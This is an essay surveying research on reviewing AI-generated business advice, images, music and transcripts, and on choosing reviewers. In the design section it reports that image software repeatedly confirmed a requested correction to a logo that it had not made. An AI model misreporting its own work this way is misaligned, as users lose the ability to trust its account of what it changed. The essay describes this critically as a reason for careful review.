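*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested AI advice with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as food stalls, poultry farms and computer shops. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. The researchers randomly assigned owners to receive either ordinary business guides or an assistant based on GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp. The assistant replied to each question with three to five suggestions. The researchers asked about revenue and profit in three surveys beforehand and four afterwards, over about two months.

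On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. But in the 2024 paper, owners whose businesses had been performing above the median did about 15% better with the assistant, and the rest did about 8% worse. The version published in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gives the weaker half's loss as nearly 10% and reports that the stronger half "may have benefited by over 15%".

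The evidence that AI advice hurt the weaker businesses is firmer than the evidence that it helped the stronger ones. In the appendix to the published version of their study, Otis and colleagues adjust their results for the number of comparisons they made. After this adjustment, the loss among weaker businesses and the gap between the two groups remain statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.02 for each), but the gain among stronger businesses does not (p = 0.09).

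The weaker and stronger performers asked similar questions, got similar advice and were about equally likely to change something. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions, and the groups differed in which ones they used. Weaker performers more often took up generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and spending more on advertising. Stronger performers found specific ones, such as a new way to get power during blackouts or a car-wash detergent that customers wanted.

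### Does the ability to judge explain who loses?

The stronger owners could plausibly tell good advice from bad, but the experiment measured owners' past sales and profits, not their judgement. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), an article for managers by the same team, gives this explanation, and its summary attributes the losses to weaker performers who "lacked the judgment to filter" bad advice.

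Other explanations are possible. In a draft from February 2024, Otis and colleagues suggested that weaker performers had asked for help with harder problems. They moved away from this in later versions, after further analysis of the messages showed no such difference. The owners' finances may also explain the result. An owner with savings can buy stock or equipment on the assistant's suggestion, while an owner without savings may only be able to afford a price cut. A price cut also does more damage to a business with a thin margin. In either case, the weaker owners could have judged the advice well and still lost money. A direct test would give stronger and weaker owners the same list of suggestions and ask them to pick out the bad ones before anyone acted on them.

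The consultants' losses are even harder to blame on poor judgement, since most of their colleagues solved the problem unaided. The experiments suggest that a reviewer must be able to judge the work and must also use that ability when a finished answer is already on the screen. Choosing the right person can secure the ability, but whether they use it depends more on how the review is run, which a later section covers.

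### When novices gain most

Several studies seem to contradict the Kenyan result. In the shoe exercise, consultants who scored in the bottom half on a preliminary task gained more from AI than those in the top half. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also cite a study of customer support in which less skilled workers gained most and highly skilled ones gained almost nothing, and a study using law school exams in which the weakest students benefited greatly while the strongest did worse.

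Otis and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings. They argue that in most earlier experiments, the AI's suggestions were nearly all good or nearly all bad, so it mattered little which ones a person picked. AI advice on running a business is a mix of good and bad, so the choice matters a great deal.

A simple formula makes the point clearer. A user's average gain per suggestion is:

**(1 − q)(1 − f)G − q(1 − d)H**

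q is the share of suggestions that are harmful, d is the user's catch rate, and f is the false-alarm rate. G is the benefit of following a sound suggestion, and H is the harm from following a harmful one. G is usually larger for a novice, because a sound suggestion improves more on what a novice would have done alone.

In an invented example, following sound advice gains a novice 10 points and an expert 4, and following bad advice loses either of them 20. The novice catches 20% of the bad suggestions and the expert 90%, and both wrongly reject 10% of the sound ones. If 5% of the suggestions are bad, the novice gains about 7.8 points per suggestion and the expert about 3.3. If half are bad, the novice loses 3.5 points per suggestion and the expert still gains 0.8. With these numbers, the novice gains more than the expert as long as fewer than about 28% of the suggestions are bad, and loses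 overall once the share passes 36%.

Both sets of findings can be true, and better AI should move more work into the range where novices do well. That supports giving novices the tool, but not letting them approve its output, because even in the favourable case they follow four out of five bad suggestions. If one of those is a five-year contract, the harm could outweigh the average gain.

### What people know about their own checking

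People may not know whether they are able to check an output. For *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*, Fan and Liu (2026) surveyed university students, mostly recruited across different parts of China, in July and August 2026. They analysed 313 questionnaires and interviewed 18 of the students. Of those surveyed, 91.6% agreed that they verified AI output. Looking back over their time using AI, 89.1% said they had become more efficient with it, but only 74.4% said they had become better at evaluating its accuracy.

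The percentages for verifying and accuracy are hard to compare because the first describes a current habit and the second describes improvement. A student who was already a good judge could report no improvement. Comparing efficiency with accuracy is fairer because both figures describe improvement, and the gap between them was about a third of a point on a five-point scale. All of these results are self-reported, and nobody tested whether the students would notice a faulty answer.

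The interviewees meant different things by "verify". One student opened the link to each paper the AI cited to confirm that it existed. Others redid calculations by hand or ran the code. Another treated agreement between different AI answers as a check, although two systems can make the same mistake. One student had accepted a wrong answer about tax law, an unfamiliar subject, and concluded that judging such answers takes knowledge of the field. Another said of judging output that "my judgment is not yet that strong". Some people do know their limits, and a candidate who admits them deserves credit.

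Whether people check AI output also depends on the task. In interviews for *When AI Output Becomes "Good Enough"* (2026), Hong found that students doing quick summaries or coding tended to accept a usable answer, while those doing complex writing or research were more likely to check. A general question such as "Do you check AI output?" therefore reveals little about whether someone will check a particular contract when they are busy.

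People may also not realize what they don't know. One researcher in Hayati and colleagues' study discovered a gap in her knowledge of software packages only when a collaborator became angry with her about it. Confidence was not a reliable guide for the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study. Familiarity with AI is no substitute for knowledge of the subject. On the brand exercise, consultants who had studied the instructional material did somewhat worse than those with GPT-4 alone, though the difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

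### A procedure for choosing a reviewer

Confidence is a poor guide, so it makes sense to ask candidates for something more specific. The shop owner might be considering three people for the contract: a niece who grew up in Lisbon, the solicitor who handled the shop's lease, and a lawyer who practises in Portugal.

1. Ask for a fault the candidate would expect in this output. "It may renew itself unless you cancel in time" is a useful answer, and "AI makes things up" is not. The solicitor could probably say this, and the Portuguese lawyer could add what local law requires. The niece might mention only stiff wording. This step rests partly on research, because Hayati and colleagues found that researchers already knew what to question in their own field, such as sample sizes and controls. Their study did not measure whether people who give better answers catch more faults.

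2. Ask what evidence would show the fault, and whether the candidate can get it and read it. The solicitor would look for the renewal clause but could not read it in Portuguese. The niece could read the clause and might not see what it commits the shop to. This step rests mostly on reasoning. The law firm that Abdulhamid and colleagues describe, with its librarian and its official sources, is an example of the step in practice and not a test of it.

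3. Try the candidate on samples that are known to be good or bad. This step also rests on reasoning, with a little support from the consultants. Those who had solved a similar problem in the preliminary round were about 11 percentage points more likely to get the brand exercise right. That is a modest advantage, and it concerns solving a problem rather than reviewing someone else's answer.

The good samples show whether a reviewer raises false alarms. Some should be correct but look odd to an outsider. Hayati and colleagues give the example of a study based on a few interviews, which might worry a chemist but is normal in ethnography. The bad samples should be well written, since the consultants' wrong answers were often persuasive.

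Candidates should also review AI output during the trial instead of doing the work from scratch. Boston Consulting Group screens job applicants with problems much like the brand exercise, so most of its consultants would have passed a test of whether they could solve the problem themselves. That test would not have shown how they handled a wrong answer from GPT-4.

A short trial can rule out a very poor candidate but can't rank two decent ones. Someone who guesses at random whether each of 10 samples is faulty will get eight or more right about 5% of the time. With 20 samples, the chance of getting 15 or more right is about 2%. A good reviewer who catches 80% of faults on average will still catch six or fewer out of ten about one time in eight. A reliable estimate takes many more cases, which usually means measuring the catch rate after the reviewer starts work.

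The shop owner also needs someone who knows which samples are faulty. The owner could ask a trade association for old contracts that went wrong, or pay a second lawyer to write a few bad clauses. For one small contract, this may cost more than it is worth. The owner would then have to rely on the Portuguese lawyer's licence and answers to the first two questions. A licence is evidence that somebody else has tested the lawyer's knowledge, though probably not by having the lawyer review a fluent AI draft.

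## Reviewing images, writing and design

Creative work is often the easiest kind of AI output to review. The owner of the kitchenware shop can tell at a glance whether the pans in a generated poster look appealing. Many different posters would work, and if a draft is poor, the owner can ask for another, having lost perhaps a minute.

These advantages are greatest early in a project, when nobody outside the project will see the drafts. A published poster has to meet more requirements than a sketch, and the owner cannot detect some of its possible faults by looking at it.

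### What professional designers accept and reject

In two studies at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand, five designers who also teach design worked on a fictional advertising brief. They had to try AI first for every part of the job. They recorded their screens, talked through their decisions as they worked, and reviewed the results as a group. The designers were also the researchers, so the studies show how experts explain their own choices, but not how many faults they missed.

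In the first study, *Expert Eyes, Machine Hands*, the designers used OpenAI's tools to create a brand for an energy drink with ingredients from the Amazon. They accepted AI output mostly as raw material. One liked that he could test and discard unworkable directions early, and found some images "more solid than a sketch" he could have drawn. Another combined two generated logos into one she liked.

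The designers rejected much of the finishing work. One called the lettering "rubbish" and drew his own by hand. Small details in logos and warning labels deteriorated during refinement, and parts of one can's design disappeared when the software placed the can in an advertisement. They also objected to images with no obvious technical fault. One designer complained that everything looked as if it came from Canva, a popular template service, and another thought a logo looked "way too similar to Nike".

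In the second study, *Creative Expertise and Generative AI in Visual Design Practice* (Matthews, Nairn and colleagues, 2026), designers had ten days and could use any AI tools. Their brief was to launch Nord Grain Zero, a cereal made from a Scandinavian grain. One designer asked for Scandinavian imagery and got ancient Greek imagery. Another received copy that treated the cereal as a zero-calorie food, which would have breached New Zealand's health regulations. A box in one poster read "scanned man" instead of "Scandinavian". An Arctic fox mascot was useless as a logo because its fur was too detailed. But the designers also kept some accidents, such as small decorative zeros that suited the product's name.

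Fixing one element often spoiled another that had been right, and the software sometimes reported corrections it had not made. One designer repeatedly asked it to move the "J" in a logo off the tagline. Each reply confirmed the change, but the letter still covered the tagline in every new image. A reviewer therefore has to check every new version against the whole brief and cannot rely on the tool's account of what it changed.

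All five designers said they became complacent and settled for work that was "passable" or "adequate". Many knew enough to see that the output fell short and thought it would not normally pass an internal review, but they accepted it because improving it further took too much effort. Discarding a draft is harder after many attempts at the same logo.

Image generators have improved since these studies, though probably more in finish than in ideas. *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave six recent systems 403 briefs based on award-winning designs. An AI judge scored the results and the original designs without being told which was which. All six systems scored below the award winners on originality, and only one, ArtArk, beat them overall. The project's code is in an online account under ArtArk's name, so ArtArk's first place deserves some suspicion. The finding on originality is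 more believable because it counts against ArtArk as well.

Carter, Foster and colleagues at Massey University interviewed ten creative practitioners in late 2025 for their report *Generative AI in the creative sector*. The practitioners worked in film, music, textiles, graphic design and other fields, and used AI mostly for administration, followed by trying out ideas. All of them wanted someone with expertise in the field to review and refine AI output before a client or the public saw it. The researchers noticed that the practitioners distrusted the output but assumed their own expertise would be enough to manage the risk. The Auckland designers' complacency is a reason to doubt that assumption.

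### What looking and reading do not reveal

The designer spotted the resemblance to Nike because almost everyone knows the Nike logo. A logo that resembled a small bakery's in another country would look original to the same designer. Similarly, a reviewer would recognise a film star's face, but not that of a private person whose photograph was in the training data. A reviewer may also not know that a slogan already belongs to another firm, or that a generated verse closely follows a published poem.

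Only people who know a culture or period can spot errors in how it is depicted. Practitioners in the Massey interviews described images in which tā moko, traditional Māori tattooing, came out as scribbles, and some kept AI out of projects centred on the Māori world. A reviewer unfamiliar with tā moko might just see a tattoo. A historian might notice a 1930s tap in a "Victorian" kitchen.

Text in an unfamiliar script can be misspelt, meaningless or offensive without looking wrong. Any English reader can catch an error like "scanned man", while the same kind of mistake in Japanese would look like decoration to someone who cannot read it.

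A picture that looks fine on a screen may be impossible to print well because it has too few pixels for a large poster or uses colours that ink cannot reproduce. It may also show a product that cannot be manufactured well as drawn, such as a teapot with a handle too close to the body for fingers to fit. Published text can contain invented facts, which the section on code, reports and legal papers covers.

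### Expert and lay judges

Reviewers may disagree about whether something is a fault even when it is visible. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI systems and writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitate 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which.

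When the AI systems had only instructions and examples, the trained writers strongly preferred the human writing. Their odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and higher numbers favour AI. For general readers it was 1.82. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion paper by Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), examined the judges' reasons. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and emotional impact. Experts wrote more about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives and how literary devices served the meaning.

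The trained writers also agreed with each other much more than general readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on quality was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for general readers. One general reader's opinion of a story is therefore a poor predictor of another's.

The experts' preference reversed after Chakrabarty and colleagues gave ChatGPT further training on individual authors' complete works. The trained writers then favoured the AI text for quality in an estimated 58% of comparisons, and general readers favoured it in 70%. The extra training had removed clichés and other habits that made the earlier AI text recognisable. In interviews, many of the writers said they could no longer confidently tell high-quality AI writing from human writing. A reviewer who relies on spotting a "robotic" style may therefore become less accurate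 when the system changes.

Professional designers disagree with each other too. In *TASTE* (2026), Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues asked ten of them to rank images from four AI systems and flag content that departed from the request. The designers agreed more than they would have by chance, but only moderately. They agreed more clearly on lettering and on whether the layout matched the request than on colour harmony. Individual designers flagged major departures in between 3% and 26% of images, a range that Zhu and colleagues attribute to different thresholds for what counts as major. An employer with several reviewers should therefore use examples to agree with them beforehand on what counts as a serious fault.

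### When the reviewer and the audience disagree

The intended audience is the better judge of which version people will like. In a dental study, *Clinical and Patient Comparison of AI and Expert Digital Smile Design*, experts chose the AI's design for a patient's smile over a specialist's in 51.5% of cases, and patients did so in 69.7%. The experts' and patients' choices agreed no more often than chance would predict, so an expert in such a case cannot choose for the patient. But the AI's designs also had slightly larger front teeth, and a patient may like those teeth without their being right for the patient's bite.

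Customers can choose between two colour schemes for a poster, but their votes don't show whether its Japanese lettering makes sense. Similarly, *Dual-pathway processing of AI-generated Chinese ink painting* (Qin, Chai and Zhong, 2026) found that 60 professional artists and 60 other viewers agreed on how expressive the AI paintings were, but differed considerably on their cultural authenticity.

"The audience" can also mean different people. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), which examined why studies of AI stories reach conflicting results, found different types of reader with different priorities. One type, mostly lay readers, valued readability and varied vocabulary. A literary magazine should test a story on people who buy literary magazines. An expert may be a fair stand-in for them, but probably not for the readers of a supermarket leaflet.

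The test should also give people the information they will have after release. Qin and colleagues cite earlier research in which viewers usually rated art lower once they learned that AI had made it. If the published work will carry an AI label, a test without the label may overstate how much people will like it.

### Better single stories, more alike as a set

A reviewer who sees one piece at a time cannot tell whether it resembles other people's work. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. Access to up to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings by 9.0%. The usefulness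 ratings included how well a story suited its readers and whether it was suitable for publication.

But stories by people with access to AI were more alike. On a 100-point similarity scale, access to one AI idea moved a story 0.87 points closer to the average of the others in its group. Stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points on this scale, so the shift was about 11% of that range.

Later studies mostly agree that AI reduces diversity. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six experiments with 1,017 participants and found that working with AI reduced the diversity of ideas by about 0.86 standard deviations, or 0.66 without one outlier. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research in which human essays added two to eight times as much to a collection's diversity as GPT-4 essays did.

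But the effect depends on how people use AI. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, suspected that Doshi and Hauser's writers had received similar ideas because the AI was given the same type of request each time. They repeated the experiment with plots that GPT-4o wrote in the voices of ten invented people with different backgrounds and tastes. Stories based on these plots were as varied as stories written without AI. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), stories from mixed networks of people and AI grew more diverse over repeated rounds and ended up more diverse than those from people alone.

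Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, offer a formula that helps to reconcile these results. They measure diversity as the average difference between two pieces picked at random. If a share x of the writers use AI, the diversity of the whole set is:

**(1 − x)²H + 2x(1 − x)M + x²A**

H is the average difference between two unassisted pieces, A is the average difference between two AI-assisted pieces, and M is the average difference between one of each. In an invented example, H and M are both 0.60 and A is 0.30. If a fifth of writers use AI, diversity falls only from 0.60 to 0.59, so early users would hardly notice a problem. It falls to about 0.53 when half use AI and to 0.30 when all do. If M is 0.70 instead, because AI-assisted pieces differ a lot from unassisted ones, diversity first rises, reaching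 0.62 when a fifth use AI. This may partly explain why some mixed groups do well.

Nguyen and colleagues tested several ways of using AI to write short stories and scientific hypotheses. With a single AI model, diversity fell fastest as adoption rose when people copied the model's answers. When the model supplied only ideas and people wrote the final text, stories were slightly less varied than unassisted ones if everyone used AI, but hypotheses were more varied. Using five models and a range of personas also helped maintain diversity in most arrangements. The researchers simulated adoption rates by mixing pieces from separate groups, so the results do not show what happens when people choose whether to use AI.

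Sameness is a fault only if the work has to stand out. It hardly matters for a notice about the shop's opening hours, but it could defeat the purpose of an advertisement. An editor who commissions twenty stories can check for sameness by reading them side by side. The shop owner can compare a poster with those of nearby shops, but not with the ones their owners are generating for next month.

### Reviewing one poster from brief to release

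Suppose the shop owner plans a week-long sale of Japanese kitchen knives. The poster will show a cook, a cartoon crane and some Japanese lettering, and the design will also go on a tea towel. The order of the checks below is a practical suggestion, mostly starting with those that take the least effort. Nobody has tested the order as a whole.

1. **Brief.** The owner writes down the dates, prices, intended customers, printed sizes and anything that must not appear, such as a claim that the knives never need sharpening. No special skill is necessary, though a designer may think of more requirements. Without a brief, the owner will tend to choose the prettiest picture and may not notice that it leaves out the closing date.

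2. **First selection by eye.** The owner generates perhaps twenty versions, discards most of them within minutes and puts the best three beside other shops' posters. A few customers can help to choose. An owner who skips this step may pay specialists to examine a design that any customer would have rejected, or publish one that looks like everyone else's.

3. **Magnified inspection.** Someone patient, with good eyesight, enlarges the picture and goes through it piece by piece, looking at the cook's fingers, the knife handles, the shadows and every word and price. (A later section deals with blind users of image tools.) Extra time helps. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people correctly identified 72% of AI images after one second and 82% after twenty. Time does not guarantee success, though. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated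 images* (2025), 165 people told AI images from real ones only 54% of the time, although they did better when they looked for longer. Both studies tested whether people could recognise AI images, which is a different task from finding faults in a poster. If nobody does this inspection, the owner may find out about a blade with no handle from a customer.

4. **Search for similar images.** The owner runs the whole picture through a reverse image search, which looks for matching pictures online, and then does the same with the crane alone. The owner also searches for the slogan and checks a trade mark register. A close match is a good reason to drop the design. Finding no match proves much less, because the search covers only the pictures in its index and can miss a redrawn copy. If the owner skips the search, the first person to notice a resemblance may be the artist whose work it resembles.

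5. **Rights and likeness check.** The owner lists any photographs, artists' names or real people used in the request, and reads the tool's terms on commercial use. An intellectual property lawyer can judge whether a resemblance is too close. Copyright does not protect a style by itself, as Chakrabarty and Dhillon note, but it can protect a particular drawing or character. The face is harder to clear, since no search can show that the cook looks like nobody real. It may be cheaper to photograph an employee who agrees to appear, or to show only hands. The owner should also ask who owns the finished design. Practitioners in the Massey interviews found this unclear under New Zealand law, and it could matter if a rival copies the crane. Skipping this check could mean withdrawing the poster, and perhaps paying compensation.

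6. **Specialist check.** A fluent reader of Japanese checks the lettering, and someone who knows the culture looks at the cook's clothes and the way the cook holds the knife. The printer checks the file. An image 1,500 pixels wide has only about 91 pixels per inch on an A2 poster, which is 16.5 inches wide, and printers often ask for 300. The crane may also need fewer colours and thicker lines for the tea towel. Each specialist can vouch only for their own part, so the printer's approval says nothing about the Japanese. Without these checks, the shop could hang a large, blurry poster with nonsense on it.

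7. **Release.** One person with the authority to stop the job compares the final file with the brief and the approved version, then orders a single printed proof. This can be the owner. The comparison matters most after late corrections, because the software may have changed a price while fixing the crane's beak. If nobody makes it, all the earlier checks may apply to a version that the shop never prints.

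## Reviewing music, speech and sound

Reviewers have to listen to a recording as it plays, whereas they can look at a poster for as long as they need. Checking an hour-long interview by ear takes about an hour, and comparing two versions of a song means remembering one while listening to the other.

A trained listener can still hear many faults directly, such as clicks, hum, distortion, a singer who drifts off pitch or a drum that lands late. An experienced engineer may also notice that a voice seems to come from a different room than the piano. Inglis's *AI & Music Tech In 2026* describes a survey of almost 1,200 music creators, commissioned by Sonarworks, which sells tools that correct for loudspeakers and headphones. Respondents saw critical listening as an essential skill, while many thought that noise reduction and manual editing were becoming redundant.

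### How rooms, loudspeakers and volume mislead

Suppose an engineer mixes a song in a room four metres long. Sound at about 43 hertz, close to the lowest F on a bass guitar, resonates between the end walls. The note is strong near either wall and weak halfway between them. An engineer who sits in the middle may turn up the bass, and the song will then have too much of it when played elsewhere.

Reviewers can also misjudge audio because of the equipment they use or the place where they listen. A phone speaker reproduces very little bass, so a reviewer who listens on one could miss a traffic rumble that a customer with good headphones will hear. Narration that is clear in a studio may be hard to follow on a phone in a noisy kitchen.

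People tend to prefer the louder of two otherwise identical recordings. One reason is that hearing is less sensitive to very low and very high notes at low volume, so turning a song up makes it seem fuller. A tool that only raises the volume can therefore seem to improve the sound. Long sessions make reviewers' judgment worse, because loud playback temporarily dulls their hearing and they get used to a harsh sound after an hour.

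### How five professionals decide what to trust

In *It's All About Speed*, McClellan and Morreale (2025) studied five music producers and engineers in New Zealand. They watched three work on a track for about two hours each and interviewed the other two for about half an hour. Most of the participants' tools process human-made recordings, and few generate anything new.

The God Particle is a tool that processes a whole mix with a combination of effects, some of which its maker does not specify. One producer was happy to use it without seeing how it works, as long as the result sounded good. That is reasonable for tone and balance, which he can judge by ear. But he had also watched videos in which the engineer behind the tool explained how to use it, and said he would not have used it otherwise.

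Another producer said of the same tool, "I can't trust it", and wanted to see the processing even if she could not change it. The display marks target zones for the signal, but she could not tell what the targets were relative to. Hidden settings matter most when the result sounds wrong, because the engineer has to find the cause without seeing what the tool did.

A third professional used Ozone, an automatic mastering tool, as a second opinion. Mastering is the final adjustment of a mix before release. When he works in an unfamiliar room, Ozone quickly shows him whether the mix has too much bass or treble, and he then goes back and corrects it himself. This works because the software analyses the signal directly, so the room cannot mislead it. Its idea of a normal balance may still be wrong for an unusual song. (A later section looks at how a machine's opinion affects a listener's own, including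 physicians judging heart sounds.)

All five used Soothe2, which softens harsh frequencies, and knew it had to be used carefully. One described an overprocessed vocal as "fizzy". A beginner who had never heard that effect might take it for part of the singer's voice.

The study explains what makes these five people comfortable with a tool, but it does not measure how many faults they catch. McClellan works as an engineer and producer in New Zealand's small, sociable recording industry, which gave him close access to the studios. However, five colleagues in one country are a narrow sample.

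### Why sound designers want fine control

Sound designers create the effects and atmospheres for films, games and other media. *An investigation of AI integration in sound designer workflows and experiences* (Garcia and Reiss, 2026) surveyed 76 audio practitioners and interviewed 20 of them. About 34% were willing to bring AI tools into their work, 26% were opposed and 38% were undecided. The practitioners preferred tools with adjustable settings, or a mixture of settings and written requests, to tools that turn a written request straight into sound.

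Fine control helps a reviewer who hears a fault and wants to correct only that. If a door slam has too much echo, a designer with an echo setting can shorten just the echo. Without that setting, the designer has to ask for another slam, which may fix the echo but sound like a different door. The Auckland designers had the same problem with the "J" in their logo.

The interviewees accepted fully generated audio mainly for short-lived media, such as social media clips, where speed and cost matter most. For films and high-end games, they wanted a person to keep control. This fits the earlier calculation of when review is worth the effort, because a slightly wrong sound does less harm in a clip that people soon forget.

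Interviewees also mentioned sounds that require local knowledge to get right, such as a market in Uganda or Mexico in the 1920s. A generated recording of the market could convince someone who has never been to Uganda, yet have the wrong languages in the background. Its reviewer needs to know Uganda as well as audio work.

The 76 respondents came from 21 countries, but 51 were men and only 12 called themselves beginners. The interviewees included nine sound designers, seven music producers and four researchers, so the results do not describe sound designers alone. Established professionals may have reasons to prefer tools that need an expert, including fear of losing their skills, which a later section discusses. Respondents rated how likely they were to use proposed features, but they might choose differently when using a working product under a deadline. The conference's reviewers read only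 an abstract and a summary of the paper.

### Telling AI music from human music

The best-known figure on whether people can recognise AI music comes from an Ipsos survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries, commissioned by the music streaming service Deezer (2025). Participants heard two tracks by AI and one by people, according to Newser's *People Can't Tell if Their Music Is Made by AI* (2025), and 97% failed to identify them correctly.

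The 97% failure rate makes listeners seem worse at this than they were, because anyone who got two of the three tracks right still counted as failing, as The Verge's *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* (2025) explains. Even so, a 3% pass rate is well below the 12.5% expected from tossing a coin for each track, possibly because people expect music to be human. A listener who heard no difference and called each track human 80% of the time would correctly label two AI tracks and one human track 3.2% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

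In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played listeners pairs of songs, each with one human song and one made with Suno, a popular song generator, and analysed the answers of 308 people. When listeners named one song as AI, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, which is no better than guessing, and 66% for pairs in a similar style, perhaps because fewer other differences distracted them. But only 57% of answers named a single song. The rest were "both", "neither" or "cannot say", which were always wrong, so roughly a third of all answers were correct.

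Listeners who had played an instrument for more than ten years were better at telling AI music from human music, as were those who knew about AI music services. But musical training helps only to a limited extent. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, Chang and Jing (2026) asked 71 people with musical training whether short melodies were by a person, by AI or by both together. The listeners were close to chance on the AI and mixed melodies, and they misjudged the human ones 54.7% of the time, compared with about 67% for guessing. The melodies came from one composer and a generator trained on his work, and had no voices or production to help listeners judge.

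The Suno songs in Figueiredo and colleagues' test date from 2023 to early 2025. Suno introduced version 6 in September 2026, according to the references in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), so current songs may be even harder to identify as AI-generated. In *Melody or Machine* (2025), listeners chose which of two songs sounded more realistic, and some sets of AI songs already scored higher than human ones.

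Software can detect AI-generated audio better than people can in some conditions. One detector in *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (2026) separated fully generated tracks from real ones without error in one set, but it could not distinguish fully generated tracks from those that mixed AI and human parts. A client who paid for a human singer over a generated backing would learn little from such a detector, and would do better to ask for the singer's original recording.

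### Whether a track serves its purpose

The shop owner's casserole video needs music that suits the dish, leaves the narrator easy to hear and ends on time. The owner can judge all of this without knowing who composed the music. If a contract promises a human composer or a platform requires a label, the owner also needs records of how the music was made.

Some signs of AI generation are faults only for certain uses. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) analysed a collection of more than 361,000 tracks and found recurring oddities in the AI music, including unusual chord sequences and parts that no musician could physically play. An unplayable guitar part does no harm in background music for a narrator, but a band that has to perform the song would need a guitarist to check it first.

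Music can also sound professional but convey the wrong feeling. In *A study on the emotional accuracy of generative AI music*, 300 participants tried to recognise the emotion a piece was meant to express. They recognised rage in 78% of cases with human music and 53% with AI music. For ecstasy the figures were 64% and 42%, but for grief they were nearly equal, at 92% and 88%. A director could therefore reasonably test a generated battle theme more than a generated lament.

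Asking people which track they like may not reveal this problem. MIT Media Lab's *What Listeners Feel vs. What They Say* reports that human-composed music evoked the intended emotions better, even when listeners said they preferred AI music. The owner should therefore ask test viewers what mood the video put them in before asking whether they liked the music.

A similar gap appears with voices. In The Advertising Club's *Sound Thinking*, Steve Keller describes advertising tests in which listeners were barely better than chance at recognising AI voices, yet human voices scored 24% higher on an indirect measure of attraction to the brand. Keller works for an audio advertising agency, which has an interest in the value of human creative work, and the article gives few details of the method. Still, listeners may respond differently to human and AI voices even when they cannot tell them apart,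 so a voice that passes as human is not necessarily right for an advertisement.

### Transcripts with sentences nobody spoke

People reviewing music mostly judge qualities they can hear, even if they disagree about them. The important faults in speech are often in the meaning, and a clear voice or a tidy transcript can hide them.

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) documented this problem in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, in *Careless Whisper*. In 2023 they used it to transcribe 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. In 38% of those cases the invented text was harmful, for example because it described violence or falsely attributed a medical condition to someone. Whisper added an account of several killings to one speaker's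 remark about a boy taking an umbrella. It invented text more often for people who paused longer, as many people with aphasia do.

Whisper is still widely used and still produces text when nobody is speaking. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested it on recordings without speech. The large-v3 version produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone, the faint background sound of an empty room, and for 97% of 600 music clips. Rates depend heavily on the choice of sounds. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the same version produced text for 40.3% of non-speech recordings. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three other recent recognisers produced text for 25% to 29% of files containing only noise.

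Developers can train a speech recogniser to output nothing when no one is speaking, but it may then leave out real speech. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper tuned for Malay that produced words for only 16.7% of the room-tone clips. It also recovered only 41% of a set of plausible phrases that were present in the audio, compared with 70% for large-v3. Zolkepli's own retrained version produced words for 2.4% of the clips and recovered 83% of the phrases. A missing sentence is harder for a reviewer to notice than an invented one because there is no text to question.

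Reviewers may also struggle to notice invented text. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) says that reviewers can recognise and remove most inventions that occur within speech, but reports no test of this. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is optimistic. Its paid annotators compared the output of seven speech recognisers with recordings of real company earnings calls. Depending on the system, 21% to 44% of transcripts contained invented text, but the researchers chose clips on which the systems disagreed, so these are not everyday rates. The inventions were often short, fluent phrases such as "thank you", "okay" and "yes", and an invented "yes" in a sales call could look like consent.

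Software that looks for invented text in transcripts is of limited help so far. The best detector that Barański and colleagues tried on large-v3 caught 58.5% of the faulty transcripts, and nearly half of its warnings were false.

Word error rate, the usual measure of transcription quality, can also make a bad transcript look good. It is the number of wrong, added and missing words divided by the number of words spoken. If a transcript of a 1,000-word interview is perfect except for an added sentence, "She agreed to pay the deposit", its error rate is only 0.6%. For this reason, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, warn against relying on word error rate alone. They also found that most of the six commercial services they tested in October 2023 dropped fillers such as "um", which suits meeting notes but not a lawyer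 who needs to know that a witness hesitated.

### Dubbing and clean-up

Suppose the shop owner, who doesn't speak Portuguese, has the casserole video dubbed into that language. The owner can hear that the new narrator sounds warm and finishes on time, but can't tell whether the translation is right. The narrator would sound just as warm if the dub dropped "não" from "não contém chumbo" (contains no lead) and told viewers that the glaze contains lead.

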